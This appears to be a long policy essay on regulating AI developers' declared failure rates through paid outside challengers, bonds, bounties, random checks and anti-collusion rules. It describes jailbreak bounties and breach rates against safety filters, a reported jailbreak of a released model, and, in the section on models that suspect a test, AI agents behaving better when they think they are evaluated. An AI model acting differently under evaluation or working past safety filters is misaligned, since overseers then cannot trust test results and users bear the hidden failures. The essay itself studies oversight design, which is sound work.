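An AI declaration could cause similar trouble. The file-editing agent might move a file to the recycle bin, or overwrite it with an empty one, and the company could deny that either was a deletion. The developer should have to add worked examples to its definition of a failure, and the adjudicator should answer questions about them in public before a dispute arises. Any later clarification should apply only to runs that follow it. Reading any remaining ambiguity against the developer, which wrote the text, removes the incentive to be vague, but some challengers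 will then search for loose wording instead of dangerous behaviour.

### The developer's answer and the appeal

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that UMA allows two hours to two days for a dispute and two to four days for a vote. Such short deadlines suit questions that anyone can answer from the news. But a failure rate may take weeks to measure, and some failures appear only after months of use, so the right to challenge a declaration should last as long as the developer offers the model.

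Once somebody files a challenge, the developer needs time to rerun the tests, check that the tasks fall within the declaration and look for faults in the failure detector. Two weeks might be enough for short file-editing tasks, but a disputed biological test could take longer. If the developer doesn't answer in time, the adjudicator should proceed on the challenger's evidence, so that the developer can't delay a penalty by staying silent. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies fixed opportunities to correct factual errors and publishing the companies' objections where appropriate. The adjudicator should be able to warn customers that files may be at risk without waiting for any of this.

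The developer should be free to raise its declared level at any time before a challenge, paying the higher fee from then on. If it could also do this without penalty after a challenge, it could under-declare every model and correct only the declarations that someone challenged.

Shi and Joo allow an unlimited series of appeals, each with new stakes, while Liu and colleagues allow a single higher review. A rich developer could use unlimited appeals to wear down a small laboratory, so one appeal to a separate panel, followed by the ordinary courts, seems better. The panel could order new tests as well as review the old ones.

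### After a successful challenge

The developer then pays the penalty, the challenger receives a reward and recovers its bond, and the register shows a corrected level. Choosing the corrected level is the difficult part, because it determines any penalty that grows with the gap between the declared and corrected levels.

The challenger's count tends to overstate the true failure rate, because challengers file when they have found many failures and not when they have found few. If the true rate is 2 deletions in 10,000 trials, only 14 percent of laboratories that run 10,000 trials will find four or more. Those that do will find 4.5 on average. A penalty based on their counts would charge the developer for a gap of 3.5 deletions in 10,000 trials when the real gap is one.

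The adjudicator should therefore run new random trials and use only those to set the penalty. This also protects honest developers. If the adjudicator adds 20,000 trials and requires six failures, an accurate declaration will fail both tests about three times in 10,000. A developer whose true rate is 5 in 10,000 will fail both about 69 percent of the time. Some challengers who are right will therefore lose by chance, which is another reason to return their bonds.

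Several people may challenge the same declaration. Barbosa and colleagues hear challenges one at a time in random order and dismiss the rest once somebody wins, so that the author's bond only has to pay one winner. That makes sense for a claim that is simply true or false. But when the claim is a declared rate, a later challenger may have stronger evidence of a larger gap between the declared and actual rates, or evidence of a different failure. The adjudicator could instead hear all challenges to the same figure together and let challenges to other figures continue.

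### Demonstrations too dangerous to publish

A record of deleted files can go on a public website, but publishing a demonstration that a model gives real help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack would spread that help.

Klyman and colleagues argue that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. This argument supports letting people look for flaws more than it supports letting them publish working examples. For dangerous subjects, a challenger should submit evidence through a secure channel to government testers, who would adjudicate. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models for misuse in such subjects, and has staff and premises that an ordinary arbitrator lacks.

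The declaration should define failure by what the model produces, so nobody has to carry out a harmful procedure to prove it works. The testers could reproduce the output on an isolated copy of the model, and specialists with clearance could judge how much help it would give. Brundage and colleagues warn that in biology, even the test questions and answer key may be too sensitive to publish.

They would give the full audit report to a company's board, its senior executives and in some cases its regulators, and give the public a summary that the auditor had confirmed as fair. In a declaration scheme, the public version could name the model, give the declared and corrected levels, and state that the testers had reproduced the failure. The developer would receive enough detail to fix the failure. If the same weakness affects other companies' models, the testers should warn those companies before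 publishing anything.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch because outside experts can't examine the evidence. Government testers may also have reasons to favour a developer, for instance if their government uses the developer's models or wants a national company to succeed. A second security-cleared team from outside the agency that made the ruling should therefore be able to repeat the test on appeal.

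Researchers who do this work need more legal protection than people who count deleted files, because asking a model for dangerous information can look like preparing a crime. Registering the test with the government beforehand would give them dated proof of their purpose. The safe harbour should require them to store the results securely and show them only to the testers and the developer. In return, the testers should have a deadline to rule, such as 90 days. If they miss it, the challenger should be free to announce that a challenge is pending against a particular model, without describing the evidence.

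## Getting enough challengers

A challenge right deters nobody if it goes unused. Taiwan's land tax relied on a single buyer who was short of money, but a scheme open to everyone can also go unused if outsiders expect to lose money by challenging.

### One laboratory's decision

Suppose a laboratory is considering a challenge that would cost $200,000 in staff time, model use and legal work. It thinks it has a 5 percent chance of winning, and it will lose a $50,000 bond if it fails. With a reward of R, its expected gain is

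0.05R − (0.95 × $50,000) − $200,000

The bond costs the laboratory $47,500 on average, so the reward has to bring in at least $247,500 on average. With a 5 percent chance of winning, the reward must be at least $4.95 million.

The chance of winning matters most. At 10 percent, the laboratory needs a reward of $2.45 million, and at 1 percent it needs almost $25 million. Halving the $200,000 cost instead would still leave it needing $2.95 million. Even if California gave challengers its full $1 million maximum penalty for a false statement, a challenge on these terms would be worth bringing only if it had at least a 24 percent chance of success.

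The reward a laboratory needs also depends on when the bond is due. If it can test first and post the bond when it files, it needs about $4 million, because it will drop the case if it finds nothing and so will rarely lose the bond. Requiring the bond before testing starts raises the necessary reward by $950,000, mostly because the laboratory could then lose the bond if it tests and finds nothing.

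### Why some developers will still under-declare

The laboratory's 5 percent depends on how many developers under-declare, and developers decide whether to under-declare partly based on how many laboratories are checking. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

In a simple version, a challenge costs c and pays a reward R. It always catches an under-declarer and never succeeds against an honest developer. If a share q of developers under-declare, a laboratory that challenges one at random expects to gain

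qR − c

which is zero when q = c/R. With a cost of $200,000 and a reward of $5 million, that share is 4 percent.

As with Shi and Joo's staked claims, complete honesty can't last, because challengers who never win stop checking, and under-declaring becomes safe. Once more than 4 percent of developers under-declare, challenging becomes profitable again and the laboratories go back to checking. The rate is stable only at 4 percent, where challengers break even and, with 50 declarations a year, two are false.

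A larger penalty alone doesn't change this. Suppose a developer saves $2 million by under-declaring and pays $20 million if caught. Under-declaring stops being profitable when challengers check one declaration in ten. If the regulator doubles the penalty to $40 million but leaves the reward alone, fewer developers cheat at first. Challengers then lose money, and some leave until only one declaration in twenty is checked. The share of under-declarers goes back to 4 percent, because neither c nor R has changed. The larger penalty would reduce cheating if the reward rose with it. If challengers always received a quarter of the penalty, their reward would rise from $5 million to $10 million, and the share of under-declarers would fall to 2 percent.

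Real companies won't settle exactly at a balance point. Some would never lie, others would take the risk at almost any odds, and challengers may need years to learn which are which. A designer can still use the formula to see which changes would help. If a test catches only 74 percent of under-declarers, as the 10,000-run test of the file-editing agent did when the true rate was five times the declared one, the share of under-declarers rises to 5.4 percent. Cheaper testing lowers that share. A laboratory might spend $20,000 on a first look that clears 80 percent of honest developers and no dishonest ones, and spend the other $180,000 only on those that remain. Challenging an honest developer would then cost $56,000 on average, and the share would fall to about 1.2 percent. This saving is a good reason to use tests that let a challenger check the count, and give up, at any time.

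### Planting errors for checkers to find

Blockchain designers call the same problem the verifier's dilemma. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, whose operators are supposed to check one another's entries. Checking uses computing power that could earn money elsewhere, and it finds nothing when nobody cheats, so each operator is tempted to skip it. If they all skip it, a false entry is accepted.

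Truebit, a system designed to check large computations for the Ethereum blockchain, plants errors so that checkers have something to find even when everyone is honest. From time to time it has the party doing a computation submit a wrong answer on purpose, and it pays a jackpot to checkers who catch it.

If an AI regulator planted two errors among 50 declarations and paid $5 million to whoever found each one, it would be worthwhile for challengers to check all 50. Checking them would cost challengers $10 million, and they would earn $10 million from the planted errors even if no developer had cheated. A developer that did cheat would be caught. The regulator would spend $200,000 per declaration, the same as if it commissioned every test directly, but it would pay only for checks that worked. It would also learn how good the challengers were. If they missed one of the two planted errors, the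 lack of challenges to the other 48 declarations would be weaker evidence that those were accurate.

The regulator could plant a flaw in a copy of the model that only registered challengers use, rather than a false figure in a public declaration, which would mislead customers. For example, the challengers' copy of the file-editing agent might delete files ten times as often as the developer declared. The developer would owe no penalty for the planted flaw. Challengers could spot such a copy by comparing it with the version customers use, so this works best where all testing already happens in a closed environment.

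### What AI bounties have drawn

Companies already pay outsiders to break their models, and their results give some idea of how many people turn up and for how much.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran on filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and 183 took an active part. They worked for an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten answers, even at half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

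Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Two days after the contest began, Anthropic promised $30,000 in prizes, and it ended up paying $55,000.

| Programme | Participation | Top reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
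| OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest, 2022 | 1,500 entries | $500 in credits | 20 prizes |
| Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty | 183 people, about 4,720 hours | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public contest, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | $20,000 | One universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Unknown | $7,500 | Six rewards by the time of a 2026 essay |

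The 2022 contest shows that a crowd may find little new. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reported in 2023 that one researcher thought none of the 1,500 entries had taught OpenAI's staff anything valuable, and attributed this mainly to how OpenAI had set up the contest.

OpenAI's current programme for safety flaws, rather than ordinary security flaws, pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn. The essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* counted six rewards in the programme's history and reported a recent average of $250, the minimum. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but adds that few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be reading its own rules narrowly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected.

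The rules are narrow. OpenAI (2026) accepts jailbreaks only in occasional private campaigns, and a report of hidden text that hijacks a user's agent qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time. Under a threshold like that, a challenger who found forty deletions in 100,000 runs would earn nothing, even though the result would refute a declared level of one in 10,000.

OpenAI pays far more for security flaws, so a skilled person choosing between the two programmes would look for those. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported that the top security bounty rose from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, describes a further increase in November 2026, with bonuses for well-documented reports, returning researchers and those who test new features.

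A promise to run a bounty therefore means little unless it states an amount. Sixteen companies promised the White House in 2023 and 2024 that they would encourage outsiders to report flaws. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored them on this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, following the wording of the commitment. It asked for bounties, contests or prizes but set no minimum, so a company could meet it with a $250 reward.

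### What a realistic reward would be

The contest prizes seem cheap for the work they bought. Anthropic paid $55,000 for 3,700 hours of work, or about $15 an hour, and all the money went to four of the 339 entrants. The others worked unpaid, presumably out of curiosity, for practice or in the hope of winning. Rethink Priorities' rule of thumb for ordinary bug bounties is one participant for every $50 of prize money, so the $30,000 Anthropic promised should have drawn about 600 people.

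But such volunteers are getting less likely to succeed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports later tests of Anthropic's defences. An attack counted as a high-risk breach if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the usual detail. Testers breached the older design about once in every 53,000 queries (13 breaches in 695,000) and a newer one once in every 113,000 (2 in 226,000). In more than 1,700 hours of testing the final version, nobody got all eight questions answered in full detail.

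On the older design, the four attacks that got every question answered took an average of 27 hours each to find. That average greatly understates the effort needed, because it excludes everyone who found nothing. Entrants in the public contest sent about 80 messages an hour, and at that pace 113,000 queries would take about 1,400 hours. At $200 an hour, an invented but plausible wage for a specialist, one breach would cost $280,000. This estimate is crude, because a tester with automated tools sends far more than 80 messages an hour, but it is eight times the $35,000 that Anthropic offers in its current jailbreak programme.

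The reward for a challenge has to be even larger than a bounty. A bounty hunter is paid for breaking the model whatever its developer claimed, but a challenger is paid only if the claim was false, so the rewards from false declarations also have to cover the cost of testing true ones. If a test costs $280,000, holding under-declaration to 4 percent takes a reward of $7 million, and holding it to 10 percent takes $2.8 million. Checking for file deletions costs much less. If 100,000 runs cost $50,000, a reward of $1.25 million is enough to hold under-declaration to 4 percent.

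Professional testers seem to do better than crowds. No bounty participant fully broke an intermediate version of Anthropic's filters, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute needed about forty times as long for one model as for another, but the increase was from about ten minutes of expert work to about seven hours, which is still short by the standards of a public contest. A crowd that spends thousands of hours and finds nothing may not contain the right people.

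The most consequential finding of 2026 also came without a bounty. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. When the US government learned of their report, it put export controls on the model, three days after its release. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's tests found that weaker models could do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so the failure may have been minor. Amazon could afford the work with no prospect of a reward, but few universities could.

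### Official checks at random

Official checks don't have to make a profit, so officials can keep checking even when every developer is honest. With the $20 million penalty, checking one declaration in ten is enough to remove the gain from under-declaring. If there are 50 declarations a year, that means five checks at $200,000 each, or $1 million a year, which is a tenth of the cost of planted errors.

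A larger penalty helps here, because the number of checks no longer depends on what challengers expect to earn. With a $40 million penalty, officials could check half as many declarations. But limited liability caps what a company can lose, so some minimum number of checks is still needed. If a company can save $16 million with a large lie and has only $50 million to lose, officials have to check 32 percent of declarations, or 16 a year, at a cost of $3.2 million. A government can still afford that, and drawing the names by lot would spare officials the suspicion that followed Taipei's purchases.

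Random checks are probably the cheapest protection available, but officials look only for failures they have thought of, and a legislature can cut their budget. Officials also need access to the systems they check. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Britain's testers could not examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Open challenges are worth keeping alongside random checks because a customer or hobbyist may stumble on something no official would have tried.

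### Standing challengers, access and computing time

Governments could also pay a few laboratories a fixed sum each year to act as challengers. A team that keeps working on one developer's models learns where to look. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that sustained work helped American and British government testers find more complex weaknesses than single evaluations would. It also reports that the testers refined their attacks by seeing the scores Anthropic's filters assigned to each request. An outsider who sees only a refusal has to guess how close the attack came. The annual payment should not depend on winning challenges, or the laboratories will avoid developers they expect to be honest, but a modest bonus for winning would give them a reason to search thoroughly.

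Free computing time lowers c. If model use accounts for half the cost of a $200,000 challenge, covering it would cut the equilibrium share of under-declarers from 4 to 2 percent. OpenAI has already given researchers small grants of credits for using its models, and Anthropic promised government testers a significant allocation of computing power after the Fable 5 episode. In a declaration scheme, the regulator should hand out the credits, because a developer could favour the least threatening challengers.

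AI is also making it easier to search for flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences. The same tools make it easier to file bad reports. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bug bounty into a public and a private programme after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Requiring a small bond with each report would deter most bad reports without discouraging anyone from testing.

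### Paying for partial findings and sharing the risk

Paying nothing for a near miss wastes useful evidence. In its first bounty, Anthropic based payment on the number of questions an entrant got the model to answer. Suppose the laboratory with a 5 percent chance of a full success also has a 30 percent chance of a lesser finding, for which the regulator pays $200,000 and returns the bond. The full reward it needs then falls from $4.95 million to $3.45 million.

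Somebody has to grade the less serious findings. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale has five levels, each several times more serious than the one below. It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could attach rewards to the top four levels, for example $8,000, $40,000, $200,000 and $1 million.

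Using the scale here would require two changes. First, it should measure a jailbreak against the tools available when the challenge is filed. It currently uses those available at scoring, so a finding could lose its value while the challenger waits for a ruling. Second, someone other than the developer should do the scoring. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that when a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its launch, Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic may well have been right, but challengers who expect the developer to decide will think they are less likely to be paid, and so will require a larger reward.

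A set of runs that raises doubts about a declared failure rate without refuting it is the equivalent of a near miss. Paying only for runs that look bad would encourage laboratories to stop testing whenever chance had made the results look bad. It would be better to pay a small fee for every registered run that enters the shared record, whatever the result.

Bringing a challenge would still be a gamble. At a 5 percent chance of success, a laboratory that brings five challenges has a 77 percent chance of losing them all, and few universities would try again after that. Investors could pool the risk by paying for many challenges in return for a share of the rewards. With 60 independent challenges, which would need about $15 million, the chance of losing every one falls to about 5 percent. But the pool could still lose money after winning some cases. With a reward of $6 million, comfortably above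 the break-even figure, it would need three wins to make a profit, and it would fall short about 42 percent of the time. A government that wanted private money in the scheme might have to agree to cover part of a pool's losses.

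## Manipulation and collusion

Larger rewards attract more challengers, but they also give both sides more to gain by cheating. A developer can make a false figure hard to refute, and a challenger can sell a finding instead of filing it. Cheating is hardest to prevent when they collude, because neither party that knows about the failure wants to report it.

### Making a false figure hard to refute

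A developer writes its own definition of a failure, so the easiest way to manipulate the declaration is to leave something out. The adjudicator can settle disputed wording in advance, but the way outcomes are counted can also conceal an omission. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an agent's badly formatted commands never run and so do no damage. In Chen's tests, an older model, Kimi-K2.5, produced invalid commands about 36 percent of the time. A contract that counted each one as a safe outcome could have rewarded the model for failing to produce valid commands.

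Suppose the file-editing agent deletes files in 10 of every 10,000 runs in which its commands work, but 36 percent of its runs break down. Its deletion rate over all runs is then only 6.4 in 10,000. A large share of runs with no result would reveal that breakdowns are lowering the rate. Chen would charge a fee for each broken command, but a declaration scheme could simply count failures such as deletions per completed task.

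After declaring, the developer could also give customers a cheaper or less careful model than the one it declared. Testers could catch this by sending the same requests to the public service and to the archived copy the developer must keep. As with under-declaration, the penalty must be at least the gain divided by the chance of detection, and Chen proves that the regulator must set it for the swap with the largest ratio. Deterring a swap that gains $5 million and has a 50 percent chance of detection requires a $10 million penalty, but deterring one that gains $1 million and has a 2 percent chance requires $50 million. Small, subtle changes can therefore be the hardest to deter, and if testers can't detect a profitable swap at all, no penalty is large enough. Better comparison tests may help a regulator more than a higher penalty.

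Training on the known tests leaves a different sign, a higher failure rate on new tasks than on published ones. If the agent deletes files once in 10,000 runs on the published sample tasks but eight times in 10,000 on new tasks of the same class, the declared rate is accurate only for the samples. Some gap can arise without manipulation, because developers fix the problems they can see, but the new tasks that the adjudicator draws for a challenge would expose the gap either way.

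A developer can also refuse access to capable testers, or admit them on terms that control what they publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions and expects different terms in future. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, outsiders might never have known it existed. A public log of every access request and the developer's answer would at least show whom the developer turns away.

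### Models that suspect a test

Even an honest developer's test can mislead, because the model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that in 96 percent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, a model considered whether it was being evaluated.

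A model can consider that it may be under evaluation without acting on that thought. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often one of its models seems to let this awareness shape a choice, but says little about how the model's behaviour changes as a result.

A declared rate could be far too low if an agent behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose an agent deletes files once in 10,000 runs when it suspects a test and five times in 10,000 when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, both the developer and the challenger will measure a rate of about 1.2 in 10,000, while customers may see a rate close to five in 10,000. The developer would have declared in good faith, and a challenger would struggle to prove the figure wrong.

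Records of ordinary use provide the best check. A regulator could have an independent team count failures in a random sample of customers' runs, with the customers' permission, and accept that count as a demonstration. The penalty doesn't depend on what the developer believed, so the developer would also have a reason to compare its test results with its customers' experience before declaring.

### Selling a finding instead of filing it

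A laboratory that finds a failure may delay reporting it until it is worth more, for instance if the penalty grows each month that a false figure stands. Meanwhile, customers keep losing files. The developer's logs would show when the laboratory first produced the failure, so a long gap before filing a challenge would look suspicious.

Paying only the first person to file a finding limits hoarding, because anyone who holds a finding back risks losing the reward. If the reward is $5 million and there is a 10 percent chance each month that somebody else files the same finding, waiting a month pays only if the reward grows by more than about $556,000. But paying only the first filer also makes it easier for a developer to buy that filer's silence. Brand-name drug companies have similarly paid the first generic challengers to their patents to delay selling competing drugs.

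A challenger might also threaten to file or publish unless the developer pays. Something similar happened at the US patent office, where anyone can ask for a review of a patent. VLSI Technology had won a $2.2 billion verdict against Intel for infringing two patents. Months later, a company called OpenSky asked the office to review one of them. After the review began, OpenSky asked both VLSI and Intel for money and offered to argue against whichever did not pay, according to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries October 12, 2022* (2022).

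The USPTO's director ruled that OpenSky had abused the process and barred it from taking an active part in the case, according to the agency's *Director Vidal issues a precedential Director review decision*. OpenSky had offered to keep its own expert witness from testifying if VLSI paid it. OpenSky said this was a counter-offer to a settlement proposal from VLSI, as IPWatchdog's *OpenSky Brief Raises Several APA, Constitutional Challenges to Vidal’s Sanctions Order* (2025) reports. This may be true, since VLSI had a strong reason to want the challenge to fail.

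OpenSky was still fighting a $413,000 sanction in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *VLSI Patent Challenger's $413,000 Sanction Scrutinized on Appeal* (2026). That amount would not deter someone who saw a one-in-ten chance of extracting $10 million. Intel's decision to join the challenge may have been the better protection, because the review then did not depend on OpenSky alone.

A challenger with no evidence can extract money too. If defending against a baseless challenge would cost a developer $500,000, the developer may prefer to pay the challenger $300,000 to drop it. Banning payments to drop a challenge would therefore protect honest developers as well as the public.

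Some rivals would file challenges just to delay a model's release. If a pending challenge kept the model off the market, and a month's delay were worth $20 million to a rival, a $50,000 bond would not deter it. The model should normally stay on sale until the adjudicator rules, and anyone who files without evidence should pay the developer's costs. Challengers should also have to name whoever finances them, because a rival could file through a front company. A series of failed challenges timed to product launches would then be easy to trace to the rival behind them.

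Finally, a challenger can bet that the developer's share price will fall. In 2016, the security firm MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took them first to an investment firm, Muddy Waters, which bet against St. Jude's shares. MedSec's pay rose with the profits on the bet, according to Fierce Healthcare's *St. Jude devices vulnerable to cyberattack say Muddy Waters, MedSec*. The shares fell almost 4 percent on the day Muddy Waters published its report.

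St. Jude sued both firms, alleging that they intentionally spread false information to lower its value (Fortune's *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016)). The security expert Robert Graham, quoted in Fortune, called the report "full of misleading details and outright lies". But an independent team validated some of the flaws, and the US Food and Drug Administration later issued a recall for many of the devices, according to *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, by a member of that team.

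Challengers could finance testing at no cost to the regulator by betting that a developer's share price will fall. A bet of $125 million earns $5 million from a 4 percent fall, the same as half of a $10 million penalty. However, challengers could profit by alarming investors, even with a finding that would not convince an adjudicator. A regulator could allow these bets but require challengers to disclose them and to give the adjudicator their evidence before publishing anything.

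### Dividing the penalty

Suppose a laboratory has a demonstration that would trigger a $10 million penalty for the developer, and the rules give half of the penalty to the challenger. If the laboratory files, the developer loses $10 million, and the laboratory and the public receive $5 million each. If the developer instead pays the laboratory $7.5 million to stay silent, both are $2.5 million better off than after a ruling, and their combined gain is the $5 million the public would have received.

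Suppose the developer hears that a real challenge is coming and gets a friend to file first, perhaps a consultancy it secretly controls. The developer pays the $10 million penalty and the friend hands back the $5 million reward, so the sham challenge costs the developer only $5 million. If the rules allow only one penalty per false figure, the real challenger gets nothing.

Raising the challenger's share to 90 percent cuts the saving from a secret deal to $1 million, which is hardly worth the risk. But a sham challenge then also costs only $1 million, so a developer that can arrange one has little reason to fear the $10 million penalty. The two amounts are always equal because each is the part of the penalty that goes to the public. No split of the penalty can therefore make both secret deals unprofitable and sham challenges expensive.

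Secrecy is worth more to the developer than the penalty it avoids, because it also preserves the low declaration. A successful challenge would raise the developer's fee and might drive away customers. If keeping the low declaration is worth another $4 million to the developer, the developer and a challenger can still gain from a secret deal even when challengers receive the whole penalty.

| Challenger's share | Reward | Public's share: saved by a secret deal, lost in a sham challenge | Total gain from a secret deal | Challengers the developer can afford to pay off |
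|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | $11.5 million | 5 |
| 50% | $5 million | $5 million | $9 million | 2 |
| 90% | $9 million | $1 million | $5 million | 1 |
| 100% | $10 million | None | $4 million | 1 |

The last column assumes that several laboratories have the same finding. Their silence is worth $14 million to the developer, and each laboratory wants at least the reward it could get by filing. At a 50 percent share, the developer can pay two laboratories $5 million each, but paying a third would bring the total to $15 million, which is more than the silence is worth.

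The government could remove the remaining gain by adding $4 million of public money to the full $10 million penalty, making the reward $14 million. But a developer whose low figure was worth only $1 million could then have a friend expose it. The developer would lose that $1 million and pay the $10 million penalty, the friend would collect $14 million, and together they would make $3 million.

A high share still seems better than a low one, because a sham challenge leaves a public record naming the challenger and the date, which investigators can examine, while a secret deal may leave no record. A challenger deserves a close look if it has no history of testing and files days after a respected laboratory registers a test.

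Chen's contracts treat all companies under common control as one party, and a declaration scheme could use the same rule to deny rewards to a developer's affiliates. The rule wouldn't cover a friend with no formal tie to the developer. If the adjudicator heard the sham and real challenges together and split the reward equally, the sham would cost the developer $5.5 million instead of $1 million at a 90 percent share, though the real challenger would get only half the usual reward.

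A separate penalty for shams would also help. If a sham saves the developer $9 million and has a one-in-four chance of detection, deterring it would take an extra penalty of $36 million, which a small company might be unable to pay.

### How drug companies paid challengers to stop

In the United States, the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 rewards generic drug makers for challenging brand-name companies' patents. The first challenger to file can earn 180 days as the only generic competitor, a right that can be worth several hundred million dollars. Some brand-name companies responded by paying challengers to give up, a practice that critics call pay-for-delay.

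The Supreme Court's *FTC v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013) concerned AndroGel, a drug sold by Solvay Pharmaceuticals. Actavis was the first company to challenge Solvay's patent. Another generic maker, Paddock, also challenged it, and a third, Par, shared Paddock's legal costs. All three settled in 2006. Actavis agreed to keep its generic off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and the others made similar promises. Solvay agreed to pay Paddock $12 million and Par $60 million, and to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years.

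The companies said the money was for other services, such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued, arguing that those services had little value.

In the Court's example, a patent brings in $50 million a year in extra profit and has ten years left. A successful challenge could cost its owner $500 million, most of which consumers would save through lower prices. If the owner instead pays the challenger to drop the case, prices stay high and the two companies divide the profit.

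The Supreme Court gave two reasons why such a payment may not attract more challengers, even though it suggests that the patent is weak. No later challenger can earn the 180 days, even if the first forfeits them, and a later challenger may also have to wait about 30 months for approval. Paying off the first challenger therefore removes the company with the strongest reason to fight. In an AI scheme, the full reward should be available to the next challenger if the first withdraws.

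The Court held, by five votes to three, that such payments can violate competition law, but it refused to presume that they do. Courts have to weigh each agreement's harms against its justifications. They don't normally have to decide whether the patent was valid, because a large, unexplained payment suggests that the patent's owner seriously doubted its validity. An adjudicator could draw a similar inference if a developer paid a laboratory far more than the value of any work it did.

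Chief Justice John Roberts objected that a valid patent already entitles its owner to keep competitors out, and that the ruling would discourage settlements. The first objection has less force against a declaration scheme, because nobody has a right to keep a false declaration on the register. His prediction about settlements did not come true in the years that followed. According to the FTC, drug companies filed a record 232 final settlements in fiscal 2016.

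Drug companies have had to report such agreements to the government since 2004, within ten days of signing (FTC's *Agreements Filed with the Federal Trade Commission under the Medicare Prescription Drug* (2006)). These reports show how companies responded as the law changed. None of the final settlements in 2004 included a payment to the challenger. In 2005, some courts largely shielded such payments from competition law, and in fiscal 2006 and 2007 the payments appeared in 40 to 50 percent of settlements. The FTC counted 40 potential pay-for-delay agreements in fiscal 2012 and 21 in fiscal 2014, the first full year after the Court's decision. In fiscal 2016, only one settlement contained either of the most commonly challenged kinds of payment.

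Reporting let the government see what was happening and bring cases, but it did not stop the payments on its own. They became more common for years while companies were reporting them. They declined after the Court's ruling, although some may only have changed form. In fiscal 2016, the FTC found terms that might be hidden compensation in 17 settlements, and such terms had increased by 70 percent in a year. *Pharmaceutical 'Pay-for-Delay' Reexamined* argues that complicated settlements now hide payments, so the apparent size of a payment may no longer be a useful guide.

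Estimates of the cost differ widely. FTC (2010) put it at $3.5 billion a year for American consumers. Feldman (2022), in *The Price Tag of "Pay-for-Delay"*, used six methods to estimate it at between $6.2 billion and $37.1 billion a year for 2006 to 2017.

The generic drug industry draws the opposite conclusion about settlements in general. The Association for Accessible Medicines' *Settlements bring more affordable medicines to market over 5 years earlier* (2025) credits patent settlements with saving the health system $423 billion since the 2013 decision. That figure covers settlements with and without payments, and the report emphasizes how long before patent expiry the generics arrived. Even a generic that arrives five years before a patent expires is late if a court would have struck the patent down sooner.

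### Making a secret deal hard to keep

Having many potential challengers helps most to prevent a developer from buying their silence, because the developer has to pay each one that finds the failure. Even if only one laboratory has found it so far, a 30 percent chance each year that another will find it gives a 66 percent chance within three years. A developer might still pay challengers to stay silent for a few months around a launch.

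The law could also void promises of silence, so that a laboratory could take the developer's money and file anyway. Developers would then be reluctant to pay in advance, but they could pay in instalments and stop if the laboratory filed. Annual payments like those to Actavis would give a laboratory a reason to stay quiet each year.

The regulator could make instalments risky too by offering leniency to the first party that reports a deal. Suppose a laboratory has agreed to accept $1.5 million a year for five years. If it can report the deal after the first payment, keep that money and still claim a $5 million reward, it gets $6.5 million almost immediately instead of $7.5 million over five years. A 90 percent share would raise the immediate total to $10.5 million, making reporting clearly better than keeping to the deal.

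Employees can also report a deal. At a 50 percent share, the secret deal in the table gains the two sides $9 million. If five employees know about it and each could earn $2 million by reporting it, buying their silence would cost at least $10 million. A penalty on the deal could fund these rewards. Some employees would still stay silent out of loyalty or fear for their careers, so a regulator can't assume that someone will report every deal that five employees know about.

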